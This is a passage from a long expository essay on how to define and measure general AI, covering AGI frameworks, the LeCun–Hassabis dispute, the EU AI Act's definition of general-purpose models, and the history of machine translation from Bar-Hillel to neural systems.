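A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it can perform well above that level on a few. In 2023 ChatGPT wrote short essays competently but was unreliable at mathematics and facts, which kept it at level 1. Systems are rated against people who have the relevant skill. A Portuguese translation engine would be compared with people who know both languages, not the general public, most of whom would score zero.

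Morris and colleagues think competent narrow AI is probably enough for a phone app that translates a sign. They expect a fully self-driving car to be narrow as well, at level 4 or 5. To count as general, a system must also have what they call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Neither the app nor the car needs many of these abilities.

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of breadth, so it fits poorly with the view that generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for this and instead proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. Morris and colleagues did not settle which tasks should count or what share of them a general system must pass. They guessed that the share would be very high, though probably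 not 100%, since no person is good at everything. A 2026 follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, found that existing tests still missed parts of human cognition and lacked sound comparisons with people.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a numerical measure of breadth. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten domains, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, from a long-established theory of human abilities and gave each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

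A translation engine could hardly take this test. One sample question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and the tenant's engine could only translate it. AutoNav would do no better. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills, so even flawless driving would score no points.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to weighting the domains equally. A system that scored 90% on speed and nothing on memory would still get nine points for speed, and he doubted that anything unable to retain new information between sessions could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers an alternative to the simple average. The method of combining scores can greatly change the result. For example, if the testers multiplied the ten domain scores instead of adding them, GPT-5's total would be zero because it scored zero for memory.

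Legg and Hutter had the same difficulty with programming languages. Someone who puts generality on a single scale has to decide how much each ability counts, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two systems. But however the abilities are weighted, one system is more general than another if it does everything the other does, at least as well, and does other things too. A general language model that translates as well as the tenant's engine is therefore clearly the broader of the two.

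### The claim that general intelligence is already here

If generality comes in degrees, people have to decide how much is enough to count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Noema* magazine in October 2023 that the leading language models already had enough. As Morris and colleagues summarised the argument, those models could discuss a wide range of topics, handle images as well as text, work in several languages and learn a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth is crucial but thought it had to come with reliability. They did not consider a model general enough if it could do mathematics but not reliably get it right. That objection is weaker against today's models than it was against those of 2023.

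In a *Nature* comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the case again with more recent models. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. People judge whether others understand something by talking to them and seeing how they solve problems, not by looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues argued that the same kinds of evidence should count for machines. They thought there was already more such evidence for language models than anyone demands of a person.

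Chen and colleagues devoted much of the article to answering objections. They argued that language models can be intelligent without bodies, because people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. They also argued that models don't need to start things on their own initiative, since the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when someone consulted it. Models learn from far more data than children do, but Chen and colleagues held that this doesn't make the resulting ability any less, just as a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard is as good as one who took a year.

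Several philosophers found these answers too quick in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the article on the blog Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition is about human tasks, some of which involve moving and handling things, so it is odd to call the demand for a body a bias towards humans. The alien on the radio might be intelligent without being able to do almost everything a person can. Will Conner thought that general intelligence plausibly requires transferring knowledge between domains and forming new goals in new situations, and that the article had not dealt with this. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, noted that the article switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same.

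Tim Maudlin raised an older problem. In principle, an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible conversation could pass any test that people conduct by keyboard, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He concluded that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent, and that how it produces its answers is also relevant. This is a serious objection to calling language models intelligent, but it has less to do with whether they are narrow, because the range of tasks a system can do is a fact about its performance, and Maudlin's table would have a very wide range.

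Not everyone in the industry agreed with Chen and colleagues, either. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do, which is almost word for word the definition in *Nature*. The disagreement is about how strictly to apply it. Chen and colleagues compared models with individual people, who have many gaps in their abilities.

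Chen and colleagues assumed that humans have general intelligence. They called the view that nobody has it coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. One of the best-known researchers in the field had publicly defended that view two months earlier.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the chess champion

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* in December 2025. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. It seems general to us, he said, because we can consider only the problems we can think of, and "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (quoted in Fast Company, 2025).

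He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible sequences of moves. Computers are good at it, yet robots still can't do what any cat can. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox. Physical skills that come easily to people and animals have been hard for machines, while intellectual tasks that people find difficult have often been easy for them.

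Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he regarded the human brain and today's large models as approximate Turing machines, able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

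LeCun and three co-authors answered him two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They were not sure that brains are approximate Turing machines, but argued that it would make little difference if they were, because a person with limited memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their example was Magnus Carlsen, the world's best-known chess player. He is much better than other people, but a program that beats him is no longer difficult to write, so they concluded that he is good at chess only by human standards.

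The Carlsen example is weaker than it looks because it only shows that people don't play chess very well, which is a matter of depth. Breadth is how many different things a person can learn to do, and Carlsen could also learn to cook or drive a van. The argument about the sliver of possible problems does concern breadth, but it sets a standard that nothing could meet. That standard would count both the tenant and her translation engine as specialised, so it doesn't help to explain why she can read her lease, write to her landlord and learn to translate, while the engine can only translate.

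Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness, since Turing showed that any general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could compute anything computable. Hassabis was making the stronger claim that brains can *learn* anything computable. Even so, real systems differ largely in how much they can do with the time, memory and data they have.

Goldfeder and colleagues wanted researchers to replace AGI as a goal with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system with this intelligence could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks that they can't. It would be measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledged that this is close to Chollet's definition, except that they refused to call it general and saw no need to use human performance as the benchmark. Most people would surely describe a system that could learn to beat them at everything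 as general, so much of this dispute is about how to use the word "general".

Goldfeder and colleagues made a more substantial case for specialisation. Traits that help an animal in one habitat often hurt it in another, so a generalist species rarely has the ideal combination for any of them. They expected the same of AI, because a system that covers unrelated tasks has less capacity for each. AlphaFold became very accurate at predicting protein structures because its developers designed and trained it for that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubted that a system that also had to fold laundry would match its accuracy.

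Their one exception was that a broad system might keep up with AlphaFold if it developed specialised parts of its own and sent each request to the right one. Some large language models already work in roughly this way, with only part of the network active for each piece of text. This is a large concession, because people using such a model would have one system that did both jobs, and its internal structure would matter to them only if it affected the results.

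### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Averaged over every possible way of scoring a finite set of possible solutions to a problem, all search methods that never check the same solution twice do equally well.

An example with three boxes is enough to show this. Each box either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the boxes from left to right, another from right to left, and each stops after finding a prize. The table shows how many boxes each searcher opens.

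| Boxes with a prize | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, without success | 3, without success |
| Right | 3 | 1 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 |
| Middle and right | 2 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 3 |
| Left and right | 1 | 1 |
| Left and middle | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **14** | **14** |

Each searcher is faster on some arrangements and slower on others, and over all eight the differences cancel out. The total would also be 14 for any other order. A cleverer searcher would do no better, because the contents of one box provide no information about the next. For example, of the four arrangements in which the left box is empty, two have a prize in the middle box.

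This seems to rule out general intelligence, since nothing can do better than chance across all possible problems. The standard reply is that real problems are not drawn at random from all possible ones. If whoever fills the boxes always puts a prize on the right, only four arrangements remain. Across these, the right-to-left searcher opens four boxes in total and the left-to-right searcher opens seven. A searcher who could notice such patterns would do well here and also in a room where the prizes were always on the left.

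The world is full of such regularities. Sand on Mars tends to lie next to more sand, and a Portuguese adjective usually agrees with its noun. In a world drawn at random from all possible worlds, experience would not help anyone predict what comes next. A system can be general in a useful sense if it learns well wherever there are patterns to learn, even if it does no better than guessing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter's measure relies on the same idea by giving simple environments more weight than patternless ones, so the theorem's averages don't apply and some agents score higher than others.

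Goldfeder and colleagues offered what they called a different framing of the theorem, but it is a separate argument. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This is true if every task needs its own share. But much of what someone learns about Portuguese grammar is useful for translating, summarising and answering questions, and a learner has to learn it only once. The range of tasks one system can handle therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, which the theorem does not specify.

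### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposed that broad ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, rather than from a single broad system. One might translate, another might plan a delivery route, and others would divide up larger jobs and check the results. Some would develop new services, so the collection could take on a task that none of its members could do when it was requested.

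This complicates the redesign test. The translation service would still be narrow, since it could only translate. But if a user described a new task, and the existing services collected the data and trained a system to do it, no person would have had to redesign anything, so the collection of narrow services would be general.

The failure to connect expert systems, each with its own simplified picture of the world, is a reason for caution about combining specialised systems. Drexler's services would be less prone to this problem because each could draw on very broad knowledge for its limited task. A single model might still work better if most tasks need the same knowledge, since every service would have to learn it separately. Since Drexler wrote in 2019, developers have put most of their effort into single models that do many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues remain closer to his approach.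 For demanding work such as science and medicine, they recommend building the best possible specialists and combining them where necessary.

### Where European law draws the line

European Union lawmakers had to decide when a model is general, because companies that provide general-purpose models have certain legal duties. They must document the models, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

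Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different systems (quoted in Open Future, 2025). The wording suggests that generality comes in degrees, although the definition classifies a model only as general-purpose or not.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it would apply the definition. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. That number of operations is roughly what is needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that an earlier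 draft set the threshold ten times lower, and that the Commission treats the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality.

The threshold is only a guide, since a model below it can count if it is versatile enough, and one above it can fall outside the definition if it is too narrow. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives the Commission's examples of specialised models that don't count, including models for transcribing speech, sharpening images, forecasting the weather and playing games. PYMNTS, a news site, also lists text-to-speech models.

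A dedicated translation engine has one mark of generality, because its output is language. But many such engines would fall far below the guidelines' threshold for training compute. The larger of the two main translation models in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, less than a four-thousandth of the threshold. Even an engine above the threshold would probably not count as general. The Commission's closest example is a transcription model, which also outputs language on any subject people talk about, but is excluded because it can do nothing else. By the same reasoning, a translation engine's range of subjects shouldn't count as a range of tasks.

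The answer changes if a company takes a general language model, fine-tunes it for translation and puts it behind a web page that accepts only text to translate. The tenant might not notice any difference. But the model could probably still write summaries or computer code, so it would very likely count as general-purpose, even though the product was narrow. The company would usually not have the duties of a model provider, because the guidelines impose them only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

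These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also differ from some scientific usage. Bengio and colleagues count certain models of biological molecules as general-purpose, but a model that produces only molecular structures would not meet the Commission's usual test, because it generates no language, images or video.

### Where the three views disagree

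Followers of Dreyfus, researchers who measure generality by degrees, and LeCun's group could all agree on what the tenant's engine can do today, but they would expect different results if its developers tried to improve it.

One disagreement is about whether open-ended inputs demand general competence. If Dreyfus was right, translating text on every subject will eventually require common sense, and a system without it will fail in ways that further engineering cannot fix. Someone who thinks generality comes in degrees would expect a translation engine to need more knowledge as it covers more subjects, but not necessarily to perform more tasks. For LeCun and his co-authors, translating text on every subject is another specialty. They would see no reason to look for general competence behind it, since they don't think people have any.

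The two views also lead to different predictions about whether general models will displace dedicated ones. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a specialist to outperform a general model whenever it has comparable resources, because it devotes all of them to one task. Someone who regards a general model as a collection of narrow skills has little reason to expect it to beat a good specialist at the specialist's own task. On the view that generality is a matter of degree and design, either could do better. A broad model might translate better because its training covered more about law and football, or worse because its developers were also training it to write code.

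Much of this depends on whether competence at one task carries over to another. If AI gets only the skills its builders prepare, there should be little carry-over, and training on law exams should not improve a system's translation of leases. Goldfeder and colleagues expect some carry-over where tasks share an underlying structure, and interference where they compete for the same capacity. Researchers who think AI can become steadily more general need carry-over to be common, because otherwise developers would have to prepare a system for each new task separately, and the work of building a general system would grow with every task.

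## Does translating any subject require understanding it?

The best-known argument that translating any subject requires understanding it comes from Bar-Hillel (1960), a philosopher who had worked on machine translation. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* describes a boy called John who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and then continues, "The box was in the pen."

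The word "pen" can mean a writing instrument or a small enclosure where children play. French has separate words for these, *stylo* and *parc*, so a translator has to choose. If the sentence is about a toy box in a pen, anyone who knows both languages chooses *parc* at once, because a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

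Bar-Hillel required a high-quality translation to be as good as a qualified translator's. Some sentences are ambiguous to anyone who lacks a particular piece of knowledge about the world, such as the relative sizes of boxes and pens, and the dictionaries and grammars in translation programs did not contain it. When he put this to colleagues, they usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on for ever. People infer such facts when they need them. He could imagine a machine that did the same, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so in the situations where a person would.

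Bar-Hillel also rejected the popular idea, suggested by the mathematician Warren Weaver in 1949, that a computer could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. He thought this was true only of intelligent readers. The passage about John never mentions how big anything is, so a program could examine all of it and still lack the information needed to choose the right meaning.

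Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occurred, and said a whole scientific article might not contain one. But as long as they sometimes appeared, a person would have to check the output. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not be possible for the foreseeable future, and he wanted researchers to build tools for human translators instead.

The word "imaginable" is stronger than his argument supports, since he had shown only that nobody knew how to write the program. He assumed that a translator needs knowledge of the world to choose correctly, and that people would have to put this knowledge into the machine themselves.

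### What the early programs produced

*Language and Machines* (1966), a report by the US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), found that no one had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing. It printed four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The Russian word *luk* can mean "onion" or "bow", and two of the programs put "onion/bow" in a list of plants. One of them also translated the Russian for cells of various tissues as "cages of different fabrics". Another program's list of laboratory animals included "the maritime piglets", a literal translation of the Russian for guinea pigs.

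A glossary of biological terms would have prevented most of these mistakes, so they were easier to fix than Bar-Hillel's example. But he warned that a glossary could make the remaining errors harder to find. If a Russian word nearly always has one meaning in chemistry, a program that assumes this meaning will occasionally produce a sentence that makes sense but is wrong, and an editor who sees only the English has no reason to suspect it.

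ALPAC also tested how well people could use unedited machine translations. In physics, their readers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The results for earth sciences were similar. A demonstration in 1954 had produced much more readable English, but from simple or specially selected sentences. The committee called such results "deceptively encouraging". Micro-worlds misled AI researchers in much the same way a few years later.

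Much of the committee's case was economic. The US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years, and there were already more translators than it needed. The committee supported further research on language with computers, but did not expect it to improve practical translation soon. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who thought that the field had met a "semantic barrier" and that machines would have to understand what they were translating. He was still convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. According to Nelson (1967) in *Science*, the sponsoring agencies had already been losing confidence and reducing their spending for four or five years, although the report is often blamed for ending American funding.

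### Choosing a subject with few surprises

Researchers at the University of Montreal avoided the barrier by translating only weather bulletins. The Canadian government began using their program, METEO, regularly in May 1977. It translated English forecasts into French, a job so monotonous that human translators seldom stayed longer than six months.

The bulletins used a telegraphic style with its own grammar. Kittredge (1981) explained in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* that virtually every sentence belonged to one of five types. The most important type described the weather itself and had to contain a word such as "rain" or "sunny". It could also include a change in the weather, a place and a time, as in "Fog along the coast this evening". METEO looked up each word in its dictionary, which labelled it with a category such as a kind of precipitation or a period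 of time. It then checked whether the labelled words fitted one of the permitted patterns. If they did, further rules put the French words in order and made them agree grammatically.

If a word was missing from the dictionary or the sentence pattern was unfamiliar, METEO sent the whole sentence to a human translator. Thouin (1982), in *The METEO System*, noted that it did not attempt even a partial translation. Rejecting these sentences made its output unusually reliable. Most of the rejected sentences had errors in punctuation or layout, and many others had unknown words, often because of a typing mistake.

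Thouin reported that METEO received about 11,000 words a day and translated some 80% of them without help, or between 3 and 3.5 million words a year. Macklovitch (1984) also put the daily figure at over 11,000, although Kittredge had put it at 30,000. Langlais, Leplus and colleagues (2005) reported in *From the Real World to Real Words* that later versions translated up to 45,000 words a day. They found only about 10,000 different words in more than four million sentences from the bulletins. They also described a 1985 evaluation of 1,257 sentences, in which 11% of METEO's translations differed from the human-revised version. Some of the differences may have been matters of taste.

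METEO had the most trouble when the weather was dangerous, because forecasters then dropped their telegraphic style and wrote full sentences. One from Winnipeg told people to be "on the lookout for these severe weather conditions". Kittredge estimated that less than 1% of a typical text was outside the usual style, so it was cheaper to leave such sentences to people than to enlarge the program. In 2005 human translators were still handling the weather alerts.

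A narrow subject makes translation easier because it rules out most of the meanings that words have elsewhere. In *The Significance of Sublanguage for Automatic Translation*, Kittredge (1985) used the term *sublanguage* for a specialised variety of language with its own systematic rules, and compared how quickly new words appeared in several of them. One set of farm market reports contained fewer than 200 different root words in 5,000 words of text, and new ones were becoming rare. The same amount of text from a register of trademarks contained over 1,100, and the number showed no sign of levelling off.

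The Montreal group's next project was much harder. The government wanted to translate 90 million words of aircraft maintenance manuals, and the hydraulics manuals alone had a vocabulary of around 40,000 words. Lehrberger (1982) found that "valve" should become *clapet* in the section on hydraulics but *soupape* or *valve* in the section on motors. A program could handle this by checking the section heading. Other sentences required knowledge about the objects themselves, more like the knowledge of sizes in Bar-Hillel's example. One passage said that a relief valve was on the left side of the engine compartment, near the hydraulic reservoir, and continued, "It is adjusted to provide automatic relief". A reader knows that "it" is the valve because people adjust valves, not compartments or reservoirs. Lehrberger suggested marking some nouns as adjustable, but recognised that this would fail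 whenever a sentence mentioned two adjustable things.

In tests, the aircraft system translated somewhat more than half of the sentences and headings. Correcting its output took at least twice as long as correcting a human draft. Slocum (1985) reported in a survey of the field that each dictionary entry took 3.75 hours to write. At that rate, 40,000 entries would take one person about 75 years. The Canadian government cancelled the project in 1981, partly because of the cost and partly because of the state of the economy.

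METEO shows that a program can translate usefully without any general knowledge of the world. But its builders had chosen a subject that rarely required such knowledge, and people dealt with the exceptions. The aircraft manuals suggest that a program soon needs it as the subject broadens, even within one technical field.

### Choosing the most probable translation

In the late 1980s researchers at IBM began to replace handwritten rules with statistics from large collections of translated text. Given a source sentence f, their method looked for the translation e that maximised

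P(e) × P(f given e)

The first term, from a *language model*, is the probability that someone would write e at all. These early language models were tables of word frequencies, much simpler than the neural networks now called language models. The second term, from a *translation model*, is the probability that f would be the source sentence if e were its translation. Multiplying them favours a translation that is both natural and faithful. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, but omits the division by P(f) because P(f) is the same for every candidate.

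Here are two candidates for "The box was in the pen", with invented probabilities.

| French candidate (e) | P(e), in billionths | P(f given e) | Product, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *La boîte était dans le parc* (playpen) | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| *La boîte était dans le stylo* (writing pen) | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The translation model scores *stylo* (a writing pen) much higher than *parc* (a playpen), because *stylo* usually corresponds to "pen" and *parc* to "park". The language model scores *parc* higher by an even larger margin, so the program correctly translates "pen" as *parc*.

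The program gets the right answer for a bad reason. A typical language model of this kind estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, so its estimate for the last word depended only on *dans le*, not on *boîte*. It gave *parc* the higher probability because French writers often mention things in the park. For "The ink was in the pen", the two candidate translations would again differ only in their last word. The language model would favour *parc* by the same 25 to 1, and the program would wrongly choose the word for playpen. Bar-Hillel had made a similar objection to methods that used a thesaurus. A program that took "pen" to mean a writing pen because "inkstand" was nearby would be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen".

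Later statistical systems stored whole phrases, which helped when the right phrase had appeared in the training text. Langlais and colleagues built one for Canadian weather bulletins, with phrases of up to eight words, and combined it with a memory of past translations. The memory helped a lot because 83% of the sentences in one set of new bulletins had appeared word for word in old ones. The combined system's output differed from the official French in about 21% of sentences, but people accepted 77% of a sample of the differing translations. If the sample was representative, only about 5% of the system's translations were unacceptable. Nobody had written any rules about weather for the system, but it still depended on the narrowness of the subject, since few other kinds of text repeat themselves so much.

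### How "box" can affect "pen"

Neural translation, which largely replaced the statistical method from about 2016, can take the whole sentence into account. An *encoder* represents each source word as a list of numbers, and a *decoder* uses these lists to write the translation one word at a time. The first such systems, in 2014, represented the entire source sentence as a single list and did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio soon added *attention*, a calculation that lets the decoder give some source words more weight than others.

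The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of this work on translation. Earlier encoders processed a sentence word by word. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, described an encoder that uses attention to update all the words at once, so any word can directly affect any other. Their system beat the best previous English-to-German results while needing much less computation to train.

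A simplified calculation shows how this could help with "pen". The network gives every word in the sentence a score for its relevance to "pen". Suppose that "box" and "pen" itself score 2, "in" scores 1, and the other three words score 0. To turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, the network raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

weight of "box" = e² ÷ (2e² + e + 3) ≈ 0.36

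The new list of numbers for "pen" is a weighted average of contributions from all six words. Suppose one number in the list reflects how bulky a thing is. "Box" has a weight of 0.36 and contributes +1, while every other word contributes 0, so this number becomes 0.36 for "pen". If "ink" replaces "box" with the same weight but contributes −1, the number becomes −0.36. The decoder can learn to write *parc* in the first case and *stylo* in the second. A real network repeats this through many layers, with hundreds of numbers for each word and several sets of attention weights.

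Nobody gives the network the size of a toy box. Training only adjusts its weights to make correct translations more likely. Those adjustments might produce a number that reflects an object's size, but they might equally produce one that reflects how often a word appears in texts about children, which would also give the right answer for John's toy box. We can't tell which from a correct translation of this one sentence, especially since it has been a famous example for decades and a modern system's training text may well include discussions of it.

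### Trained on one subject, tested on another

Early neural systems depended heavily on the subjects in their training text. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained separate German-to-English systems on law, medicine, information technology, the Koran and film subtitles, and tested each on all five. They also trained systems on all five subjects combined. The table gives some of the results in BLEU, a score out of 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

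| System | Law | Medicine | IT | Koran | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, trained on law | 31.1 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Statistical, trained on law | 34.4 | 18.2 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Neural, trained on all five | 30.5 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 17.9 | 26.4 |

Scores in different columns aren't comparable, because some texts are harder to match than others. But in every column outside law, the systems trained on law did far worse than the system trained on everything, and the neural one did worse than the statistical one. A neural system's errors could also be harder to notice. Given a German subtitle meaning "Look around you", the neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." METEO would have rejected the German sentence, but the neural system produced fluent English with little connection to it, the kind of error that Bar-Hillel feared an editor would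 miss.

In the last row of the table, a single network trained on all five subjects came within a point of the neural system trained only on law when translating legal text, and it beat the specialized systems for medicine, the Koran and subtitles. It was clearly worse only on IT, where the specialized system scored 42.1. The law system's failures therefore reflected its training data and were not evidence that each subject needs its own system.

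Developers now often start with a language model already trained on text about almost everything, then train it further to translate. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) describes one such system, entered in a competition for translating documents with specialist vocabulary. The data used to train it to follow glossaries came entirely from medicine. The competition documents covered other subjects, including car parts, and the system still used the required terms 94.2% of the time. A 2017 system trained only on medicine would probably have produced nonsense. The scores from that year now mainly show the danger of training on too little text, although unusual subjects and languages with little written material remain harder.

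### Specialist terms

A translation can be accurate and still use the wrong words for its readers. Spanish-speaking programmers use the English term *pull request* for a proposed change to shared code, but a general translation system may produce *solicitud de extracción*. In the terminology task at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, the organisers provide a glossary with each document to prevent this, and measure how often the competing systems use the prescribed terms. The table shows some of the 2026 results, in per cent.

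| Translation | English to Polish | Spanish to Basque | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.6 | 99.1 | 96.4 |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.4 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| TaT | 97.2 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| SalamandraTA | 93.2 | 95.2 | 94.2 |

SalamandraTA scored 2.2 points below the human reference on average. Several systems scored above the reference in Polish, but the leading systems all scored below it in Basque.

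These results show that systems can use specialist terms correctly across long documents, but they are weak evidence about understanding, because the glossary supplies the answer. The system has to learn to consult it. Liao and Melero found that systems learn this poorly from much ordinary training, since the glossary often gives the word the model would have chosen anyway. In a controlled experiment, they replaced these easy examples with the same number of examples where the model's own choice was wrong, and term accuracy on an earlier WMT test rose from 78.7% to 89.9%.

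A higher score doesn't always mean a better translation, either. The Polish glossary gave *klapa bagażnika* for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", the British and American names for the same part of a car. A system that followed the glossary would translate "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" as the Polish for "both the boot lid and the boot lid". A human editor would change this and lose a point. The human reference's score of 93.6% in Polish may partly reflect such changes.

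### Sizes and pronouns

Pronouns test Bar-Hillel's claim better. Consider "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". In French, "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine, so "it" becomes *il*. If the last word is "small", the pronoun refers to the suitcase and becomes *elle*. As with the toy box, the translator has to know what fits inside what. Because the two sentences differ by only one word, a system that always picks the more common pronoun will get one of them wrong.

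Hector Levesque and other AI researchers collected pairs like this as a test of common sense and named them *Winograd schemas*, after the creator of SHRDLU. In 2021 Denis Emelin and Rico Sennrich used German, French and Russian versions to test neural translation systems. They found that the systems were strongly biased towards particular pronouns and failed to use the word that settled the meaning. Translation of ordinary text had improved enormously by then, but the systems still had the weakness that Bar-Hillel's example described.

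General language models had already done much better on the English versions. By 2019 a model fine-tuned on similar questions answered about 90% of the original set correctly. Some of that success came from accidental clues in the wording, and the questions had been public for years. But models have since become much better at questions about everyday physical situations, including new ones. Claude's remark that a large block would fall off a pyramid required the same sort of knowledge as the suitcase question. A translation system built on a general language model starts with some of this knowledge instead of having to learn it from pairs of translated sentences.

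Longer context also helps. Many earlier systems translated each sentence separately, so if "it" referred to something in the previous sentence, they could not use that sentence to choose the pronoun's gender. SalamandraTA works on chunks of about 500 words, though a pronoun near the start of a chunk may still refer to something in the previous one.

### Hofstadter's criticism

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published *The Shallowness of Google Translate* in *The Atlantic*. Google had switched to neural translation about a year earlier, and newspapers had reported that its translations were close to human quality. Hofstadter, who had translated books himself, thought the program processed words without any idea of what they stood for.

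His first example was about a couple who have two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so Google Translate produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which doesn't show who owns which car. A French writer can add *à lui* and *à elle* ("of his" and "of hers"), but only after noticing that the contrast is the point of the sentence.

Another example was a German passage about Austrian universities after the First World War. It said that nationalist professors wanted to keep out the *Ungeraden*, meaning people they considered undesirable. The program translated this as "the odd", which is what the word means when applied to numbers. It also translated *Wissenschaftlerinnen*, which means female scientists, as "scientists". As a result, the English said that there were few scientists at the universities, when the author meant that few were women.

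Other tests soon supported part of this criticism. In 2019 Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues gave six translation systems English sentences in which a pronoun showed whether a person, such as a doctor or nurse, was a man or a woman. All six tended to ignore the pronoun and translate according to stereotype, making doctors male and nurses female.

Today's general language models have much less trouble with Hofstadter's examples. They routinely add *à lui* and *à elle* where French needs them and can explain why. The article has been online since 2018 with his own translations beside the program's, so success on those exact sentences would prove little. The Winograd schemas and similar tests are better evidence because researchers can keep writing new ones. *Ungeraden* is the hardest of his examples because the author used an ordinary word in an unusual sense, which a translator has to work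 out from the politics of the period. Dedicated translation engines that work one sentence at a time probably still have trouble with such cases.

Hofstadter had long argued that the brain is itself a kind of machine, so he did not think that machines were incapable of understanding. He objected to a method that he thought bypassed meaning. In a 2023 interview, he said that newer language models had upset some of his most basic beliefs about the mind.

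### Where the knowledge came from

Machine translation may have succeeded because it never needed knowledge of the world. Weather bulletins fit this explanation, and so does the program that chose *parc* because parks are common. Translators also don't have to resolve every ambiguity. Finnish uses the same pronoun, *se*, for a trophy and a suitcase, so a system translating into Finnish can translate "it" correctly without determining which one is too big. Bar-Hillel accepted that his example would fail in a language with a single word for both kinds of pen, though he thought such a language extremely unlikely.

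But this explanation doesn't work for every subject and every language. A system that consistently chooses *il* for the trophy and *elle* for the suitcase, in sentences new to it, must be using something that varies with size. Whether that counts as knowledge is partly Searle's question about minds, but in translation it does what Bar-Hillel thought only knowledge could do.

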